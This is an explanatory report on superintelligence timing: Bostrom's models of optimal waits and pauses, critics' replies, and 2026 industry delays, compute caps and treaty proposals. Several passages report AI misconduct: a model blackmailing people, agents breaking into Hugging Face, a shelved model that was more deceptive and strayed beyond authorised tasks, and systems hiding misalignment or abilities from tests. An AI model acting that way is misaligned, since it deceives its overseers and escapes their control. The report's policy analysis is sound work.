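The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance that they survive until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. P₀ is the transition risk today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105.

Waiting is worthwhile until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). This rule is much like the one for the impersonal view, except that ordinary death, at 2.5% a year, replaces background risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by about 10% a year, the best wait is 30 years on the impersonal view with a background risk of 0.1%, but eight months in Bostrom's model. People should then accept the remaining 19% risk.

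| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

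As on the impersonal view, very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. In the last column, if the risk falls by 90% a year, waiting two years brings it down to about 1%. If it falls by 0.1% a year, waiting ten years lowers it from 80% to only 79%, while more than a fifth of the people waiting die. The longest waits in that column are at the intermediate rates of 1% and 10% a year.

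These waits are much too short because Bostrom gives everybody the same 2.5% chance of dying each year, to get a life expectancy of 40 years. In reality, young people are much less likely to die than old people. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or only about 0.75% of the world's population. Using 0.75% instead of 2.5% lowers the risk worth accepting from 19% to 6% and lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The right wait is probably a little shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

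### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

The basic model values a year of life in the 3300s as much as one next year. Bostrom then discounts future years by 3% a year, next assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally assumes that people are averse to gambling with their lives. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The second-column figures below the first row follow from his formulas.

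| Model | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| With a better life | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| With risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

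Discounting has a large effect because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those years are worth about 33 years of life today, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the one they expect, instead of 35 times as much, so people should be less willing to risk the years they already expect.

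A better life after launch makes people more impatient, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, launching immediately is never best if the risk is above 34%, no matter how good life would become. When the potential gain is very large, people's main concern is living long enough to get it. Waiting helps with that as long as the chance of a good launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the death and discount rates combined.

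The effect of the discount rate also depends on how much better life becomes. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life stays equally good. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Bostrom also accounts for risk aversion, pointing out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He uses a formula from health economics in which doubling a person's remaining life makes it only about 67% more valuable. Including risk aversion lengthens most waits slightly.

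The unrealistic death rate matters less in these versions because discounting now accounts for a large part of the loss from waiting. But in the version with discounting and a better life, replacing it with an actual death rate of 0.75% still changes the best choice at 20% risk from launching immediately to waiting about two and a half years.

### Why approach quickly and then pause?

In the models so far, safety improves at a constant rate and somebody could launch superintelligence today. Bostrom then divides the wait into the time before human-level AI exists and a deliberate pause between its arrival and its release at scale.

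He expects a burst of safety progress at the start of the pause. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can run it in confinement, look for the ways it fails, adjust its weights, and use it to help with the research. Progress then slows because the easiest discoveries come first. In one of his scenarios, human-level AI is available immediately and the pause has four stages. The last column, calculated from his formulas, includes discounting, a better life and risk aversion.

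| Time since human-level AI arrived | Yearly fall in risk | Waiting pays while risk is above about |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 70% | 2% |
| Next 12 months | 25% | 9% |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 27% |
| After that | 2% | 43% |

If the risk is 20% when human-level AI arrives, the first stage of the pause cuts it to 14%. The second stage is worth waiting for because the risk is still above 9%, and it cuts the risk to 10.5%. After that, waiting reduces the remaining risk by only 5% a year, which isn't enough to justify a longer delay at that level of risk, so the best pause is about 16 months. The best pause is under four months if the risk starts at 5%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%, in which case people launch at a risk of 32%.

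Bostrom also asks whether people should bring human-level AI forward if they could. Suppose it would otherwise arrive in ten years, and the 20% risk would fall by 5% a year until then. If people wait for it and then pause for 3.6 months, the risk at launch is 8.3%. If they get it now and pause for 16 months, the risk is 10.5%, but the launch comes nine years sooner. In the model, about a fifth of people alive today die during those nine years, so the earlier launch is better. At actual death rates, about 7% would die, which is still well above the 2.2 percentage points of extra risk.

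Bostrom sums up this plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It requires someone to actually pause at the end, when the system is most valuable and rivals may be close behind. The world may also become more dangerous during the pause, for instance if other AI systems help people make biological weapons. When Bostrom assumes that the death rate doubles after human-level AI arrives, the 16-month pause shrinks to less than seven months.

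### What if the burst is small?

Nobody has measured how large the burst would be. Anthropic's success in training Claude not to blackmail people suggests that researchers can make quick progress on a fault once it appears in a model, but one fault in a 2025 model is weak evidence about superintelligence.

Bostrom's tables let us compare a world with a burst to one without. In both, the risk falls by 10% a year until human-level AI arrives, which happens in ten years unless people speed it up. Without a burst, the risk keeps falling at that rate afterward.

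| Risk today | Best launch date, with a burst | Best launch date, without | Pause if AI arrives in year 10, with a burst | Pause, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Year 1.3 | Year 1.1 | 4 months | None |
| 50% | Year 4.1 | Year 8.4 | 1 year | None |
| 80% | Year 8.0 | Year 12.5 | 16 months | 2.5 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 20% still has reason to speed up without the burst, because people die while they wait, but no longer has reason to pause. For someone at 50%, the best launch date moves back by more than four years, which removes most of the reason to hurry. At 80%, no reason to speed up remains, and the best plan is to let human-level AI arrive on schedule and then pause for longer.

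Without a burst of safety progress once human-level AI exists, a year of safety research is worth the same before that point as after it. Delaying training is then as useful for safety research as delaying release, and it avoids the risk that someone steals the trained system before its release.

### Testing before launch

All of these plans fix the launch date in advance, but people could decide when to launch as they test the system. In Bostrom's testing model, nobody knows how dangerous the first human-level AI is. Its risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 40% risk fails the test 40% of the time.

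The first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. A single pass is therefore weak evidence, but a run of passes or failures soon separates the terrible systems from the rest.

The best plan is then to respond to test results, launching once the estimated risk is low enough and otherwise continuing to work. Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, the average wait rises from 1.3 to 3.2 years and the risk at launch falls from 20% to 17%. In another, the wait falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the risk rises from 15% to 17%, because people no longer hold back systems that are probably fine. People are better off in both cases, though the gain is never more than about 4%.

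Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision. His model also assumes that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the tests. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out in another context that a misaligned superintelligence may be able to hide its misalignment. If so, the most dangerous systems might pass most often, and each pass would give people false confidence.

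### Who gains from an early launch?

The best launch date varies from person to person. Someone with ten years left has more reason to hurry than someone with sixty, and people who are poor, ill or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of social policy do, favours an earlier launch.

At the other extreme, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting another year barely lowers such a person's chance of survival, though it postpones any improvement in their quality of life.

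The best date would also be much later if life beyond about 70 added little value, as some people believe. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom's averages assume that everyone gets the longer life. A commenter on his paper asked what happens if only about 3,000 billionaires do. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the go/no-go limit would fall from 97% to about 0.001%.

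The average can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose 1% of people get 1,400 years and everyone else still gets 40. The average rises to about 54 years, which makes a risk of up to 25% look worthwhile, even though 99% of people would be risking their lives without gaining any years. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country or the people behind the launch might gain more than others, but he sets this aside. That is a serious omission, because the case for speed is supposed to rest on the interests of everyone alive.

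The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If some failures are worse than death, the acceptable risk is lower than any of Bostrom's figures.

### People who care about the future

The fiercest objection was that Bostrom's approach leaves out future generations. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared it to advising someone who is willing to kill anybody to live longer. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Under the go/no-go model, any chance above 3% would indeed have justified that gamble.

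Bostrom replied that philosophers normally work out what a view implies without endorsing it, and that he had done the same for the impersonal view in earlier papers such as "Astronomical Waste". He thought the person-affecting view might be part of a better, more complex view, and that it came closer to how governments behave than equal concern for all possible future people does. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends, and that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste.

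Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that is harder to answer. He argued that people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end, so a model of their interests should include these wishes. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for parents favours speed, and that the two may roughly cancel out. But nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom said that this wish belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

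It is unclear how strong this wish is. One commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest way did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Even a weak wish would change the answer a lot. Another reader reran Bostrom's basic model, assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait grew from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

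Haggstrom thinks most people would not accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient decides only about their own operation, while a failed launch would also kill everyone who had refused. When Kulveit made a similar point, Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, and that the real process probably won't be very legitimate anyway.

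### How much life would AI add?

Some critics thought the 1,400-year figure was too high, and others thought it was far too low. One critic claimed that a million years would make an immediate launch look right in nearly every case. That is wrong even in the basic model, where the best wait for a 50% risk falling by 10% a year would shrink only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Bostrom replied that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI is quite dangerous, and that the later models don't depend on it. He is right about the later models, because at a 3% discount rate a life of a billion years is worth only about 33 years today, almost the same as one of 1,400 years.

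If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, a 3% discount rate would cut the go/no-go limit from 33% to 15%.

Other critics asked why only superintelligence should be able to extend life. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, perhaps with help from weaker AI, and some people hope that doctors will one day revive patients who were frozen after death. Bostrom tests what happens if death rates fall to the post-launch level as soon as human-level AI exists, before anyone launches it. With a 50% risk and the 5%-a-year third stage, the best pause grows from 16 months to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years if the discount rate is 1.5%. He says such a breakthrough could push the best launch date back considerably, but he never estimates how likely it is. He agreed with one commenter that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. He was less hopeful about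 freezing, because hardly anyone has signed up for it in decades.

### How people may use the 97% figure

Kulveit expected people to quote the paper loosely, as if it showed that speeding up is a good idea, and to fall back on its narrow assumptions when challenged. Haggstrom shares this fear and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. Bostrom conceded that Kulveit's prediction was plausible. He said the same had happened to much of his other work, and that he had no particular talent for controlling his message.

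One commenter pointed out that in the go/no-go model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is exactly as bad as certainly killing 97% of people, so killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years would also count as worthwhile. Bostrom replied that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. He also said that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the model shows only when life expectancy rises. That is a fair reading of the model, but his paper's table of these limits is titled "Acceptable AI-risk".

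The risk that remains at the best launch date is the useful number for deciding when to launch. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the remaining risk is 19% in Bostrom's basic model and about 6% at actual death rates.

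## How much delay is achievable, and what does it buy?

In models of when to launch, the recommended wait ranges from a few months to several decades, depending on the assumptions. The training delays that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted weeks. The achievable delay depends on who takes part, and its value depends on what continues in the meantime.

| Who delays | Rivals | Chips | Algorithms and small experiments |
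|---|---|---|---|
| One company | All carry on | Supply keeps growing | Carry on elsewhere, and usually at the company too |
| Several companies, by agreement | Companies outside the agreement carry on | Supply keeps growing | Carry on unless the agreement covers them |
| One country, by law | Foreign laboratories carry on | Supply keeps growing unless the law limits it | Carry on unless the law limits research |
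| Many countries, by treaty | Non-members and secret projects carry on | The treaty could limit supply | Hard to stop, because small experiments are easy to hide |

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next model in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, until January. The delay will be longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

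*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and limited its own use of one frontier model until it has done more tests. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier in the year.

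As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. The promise doesn't mention safety research, so safety teams could use the model for two weeks before capabilities researchers do.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities were advancing so fast that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic decided in November to delay because it wanted better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, not because of any incident.

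Amodei still opposes stopping altogether. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, thinks the benefits are very large, and believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he lost that last belief. The benefits matter to him personally, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would probably expose such a public promise if it were a sham. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who may be able to check.

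### How six weeks can shrink to three days

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anthropic has postponed one large training run, but its researchers are still running smaller experiments and looking for better algorithms. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever they have found by then. They mainly lose six weeks of help from the new model.

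This loss can be small. In a hypothetical case where the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, 42 days without it would lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. If it would make research 50% faster, the loss would be 21 days. The AI Futures Project uses a far more detailed model, which Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the delay. The delay would be much longer if the postponed model were itself the first dangerous one, since that model would arrive weeks late.

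Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". He and Lifland may both be right, because Amodei seems to be talking about the date of Anthropic's next model, while Lifland is talking about the date when some model, perhaps a later one, becomes dangerous.

The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, because it would apply to every new frontier model. Häggström (2026) multiplies 14 days by six generations of models and gets 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He says even that figure is generous, because it assumes no progress during each wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers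 lose less than the full wait each time because they can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei wants a law that would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The table compares these measures with a proposed limit on the computing power companies may use for capabilities research.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
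| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
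| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | An intelligence explosion | About a year |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project or from other people using its model, so they aren't independent. If the model overstates how easily research continues without the newest AI, most of the estimated delays are too short. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, but as Gould and Bostock point out, the waiting period he now proposes would gain only a few months.

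### What the time is worth

The length of the delay is a poor measure of what Anthropic's decision achieves. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety worldwide. If dangerous capabilities arrive two and a half days later, they can do about 7 more researcher-years of work. If the 100 people Anthropic is moving stay in their new jobs for a year, they do 100 researcher-years of work, and capabilities research loses their help. Even a delay of the full six weeks would add only about 115 researcher-years.

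Gan reaches a similar result in a model where a company reallocates computing power instead of people. Moving chips from serving customers to safety research early in takeoff lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, without delaying more capable AI. Within the same limit on what customers may lose, the best plan that also took chips from capabilities research lowered the risk by at most about one more percentage point. Gan had to assume how productive safety research is, and these figures depend on that assumption.

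Anthropic may gain the full six weeks to improve its security, because nobody can steal a model's weights before the model exists. But thieves can still steal the algorithms that its researchers find during the delay.

### When one company stops and its rivals don't

OpenAI has slowed down too. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune in August that it paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

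OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept a flawed product from customers and from competitors who might have distilled it. That decision would have slowed OpenAI's own research only if the company had also stopped using the model in-house.

A company that stops alone may also hand the lead to someone less careful. A commenter on the LessWrong post imagined a company that estimates an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI itself and 60% if a rival does. Stopping for good then lowers the chance by 20 percentage points unless the company persuades others to stop. If a slowdown by everyone would raise the chance to 95%, the company would need at least a 57% chance of persuading its rivals for stopping for good to be worthwhile.

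Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues for a gamble with a smaller downside. A company could stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. If the lost lead made the outcome of a failed attempt only 3 points worse, the company in the example would need just a one in six chance of persuading the others. But it would have to judge whether its rivals were really responding. Irving admits that the evidence would be ambiguous, and that companies don't usually act on ambiguous evidence.

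### Agreements among companies

Many employees of AI companies want a joint slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,000 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

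An agreement needs a measure that outsiders can check. Pachocki has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Developers would promise not to go below a given loss until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which companies rarely do.

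Loss has the advantage of being a number, but a company could obey the limit and still make its models much more capable. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. For example, a model that had never seen the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly. The three would accept loss limits as one part of a larger set of rules.

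### What a national law could do

A law can bind companies that would refuse to sign an agreement. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the SAFE AI Act would let the American government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in about July 2028, after the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher.

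The AI Futures Project prefers to limit the computing power used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose how they use their chips and independent auditors to check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The rest of the computing power would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research.

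Hardware growth would gradually undo a cap like this. If the company's stock of chips triples every year, as the world's stock of AI computing power did in 2025, 15% of next year's stock will equal 45% of today's. After about 16 months, the company would be using as much computing power for capabilities research as it did before the cap. Lifting the cap then would let it more than quadruple that amount almost at once.

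The usual objection to a national slowdown is that China could catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a one-year delay could use up the whole lead if Chinese companies kept their pace. They would probably slow down somewhat too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have weaker models to distil and fewer good algorithms to steal.

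Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the lead in months is the wrong thing to measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and as AI does more of the research, that advantage will increasingly let the US run more automated researchers and experiments. On this view, the US could lose a few months and regain them. The argument is weaker if China pools its chips in one project and the US doesn't, or if American export controls fail.

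### The case for an international halt

Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than any American lead. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If he is right, rivals abroad would have to slow down as well.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the successor to the institute where Shulman worked in 2010, set out a plan for delay. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous AI research until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the plan covers how each could verify the other's compliance.

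MIRI's case rests on the view of Yudkowsky, its co-founder, and Soares, its president, that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. If they are right, a careful company's lead offers no protection, and a slowdown by one country only changes who causes the disaster.

They want to ban research into better algorithms as well as large training runs. Without a ban on that research, a limit on computing power becomes less useful every year. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a dangerous system by two-thirds each year. A limit set at one-thousandth of the amount needed today would then work for only about six years, unless governments kept lowering it.

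Most people would see a weaker case for a halt if they put the risk of disaster at 10%, as Ord does, than if they thought disaster almost certain. But a halt can be partial. The AI Futures Project's proposal, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing laboratories to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Lifland wants the US to pause as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

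Amodei calls stopping or pausing infeasible. The two governments have cooperated only a little so far, taking steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. That is more than many people expected, but a hotline requires much less of each country than inspections of its data centres would.

### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than having none, and lists ways in which it might fail.

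If a pause comes too early, researchers may have only weak systems to study, and the public may decide that the wait was pointless and refuse another one. Some critics of pauses add that before GPT-3 in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and made little progress. Advocates can reply that this no longer applies, since today's models can already deceive people and break into computer systems. Nobody can know in advance when the last safe moment to pause will be, and a pause that comes too late can't be redone.

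During a delay, the work may **move elsewhere**, perhaps to a country or company that takes less care. This risk is greatest when one company pauses alone and smallest under a treaty. Advocates of an international halt see the risk as a reason to include more countries. That is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide before a treaty exists.

Developers may also evade the rules by training in secret. Advocates of delay compare large data centres to nuclear material, which governments already control, and say that data centres are no harder to police today. They also doubt that enforcement would push the world towards totalitarian rule, as Bostrom fears it might, since controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons haven't done so. The comparison with nuclear material is convincing for the largest training runs but much less so for algorithm research, which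 a few people might do with a modest number of chips. Detecting that research would require more intrusive surveillance.

A pause might become permanent, and humanity would then lose most of the benefits of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues propose a halt only until development can continue safely. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Such a treaty is compatible with that goal only if governments would recognise that AI had become safe and agree to end the treaty. They could at least specify in the treaty what evidence would be enough to end it.

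Finally, a pause may end in a **sudden catch-up**, because chips and better algorithms accumulate during it. This is the overhang argument applied to a deliberate delay. Pause advocates answer that a pause that ends this way has failed, and MIRI's agreement does restrict research as well as training. Anthropic's delay doesn't restrict research, so the run that starts in January will probably benefit from six weeks of better algorithms. Six weeks is too short to create much of an overhang, but a ten-year ban on large training runs could create an enormous one if it left chip factories and algorithm research alone.

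### Should delay wait until systems are nearly dangerous?

A company with a three-month lead can't delay for much more than three months without falling behind, so there is a case for saving the delay until it would help most, shortly before the company would build a dangerous system. Researchers will then have something close to that system to study, and AI to help them. If AI makes safety researchers five times as productive by then, they will get as much done in six weeks of delay as they would in thirty weeks today.

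The blogger Scott Alexander defends a version of this, which he calls "plan C". Careful companies would build powerful AI with as long a lead as possible, use the lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that in practice people who only want their own side to win would follow the same plan, since both goals require going as fast as possible now. Alexander opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"), the policy of leaving a reckless AI company at once and warning the public.

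Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares late delay to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Westover also expects companies to face great pressure to continue, and nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe. An outside auditor might therefore approve a model that should have been stopped.

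Saving delay for later also makes less sense for work that nobody can compress. Diplomats can't fit several years of negotiation into six weeks, however much help they get from AI.

The modelled effect of Anthropic's delay weakens the case for saving delay for later. If six weeks without a new pretraining run set progress back by only two or three days, Anthropic has used up hardly any of its lead and can still delay again. This argument doesn't apply to a year-long cap on research, which a company or country might be able to sustain only once.

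### Rules that don't need a date

Suppose a law passed in 2026 forbids training more capable models starting in 2030. If dangerous AI becomes possible in 2028, the law is two years too late. If it becomes possible in 2050, the law blocks twenty years of useful work. A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain level of ability starts at about the right time in both cases, so legislators don't have to agree on a forecast.

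*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), a forum post, describes such a rule. A developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a model's exact weights. The developer may then use the model only for safety testing for a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The rule covers a family of models once any of them is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor can end the wait early, for example to allow the repair of a model that is already doing damage.

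The company can keep training while it waits. The post allows this partly because better algorithms would accumulate if training stopped, and partly because companies would then have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Lifland and a colleague think a cap on computing power is about as good as this kind of rule, or slightly better (*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, 2026). Ideally they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting rule has more effect in the long run.

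Capability rules depend on good measurements. A model that recognises a test may hide what it can do, and a company may choose harder tests so that its models trigger the rule later. The threshold also has to leave time to act. If a government needs four months to enforce a halt, and models become dangerous three months after reaching the threshold, the halt takes effect a month too late.

A company can leave more time by counting the abilities it expects, as well as those it has observed, toward a safety threshold. Anthropic's safety policy does this in its threshold for progress accelerated by AI. On 10 November 2026, the company said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

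Acting on expected abilities gives a company more time to slow down, but it makes the rule depend on a forecast again. Anthropic made this forecast about itself, and outsiders can't see the evidence it redacted from METR's report. A regulator applying such a rule to every company would need access to such evidence.
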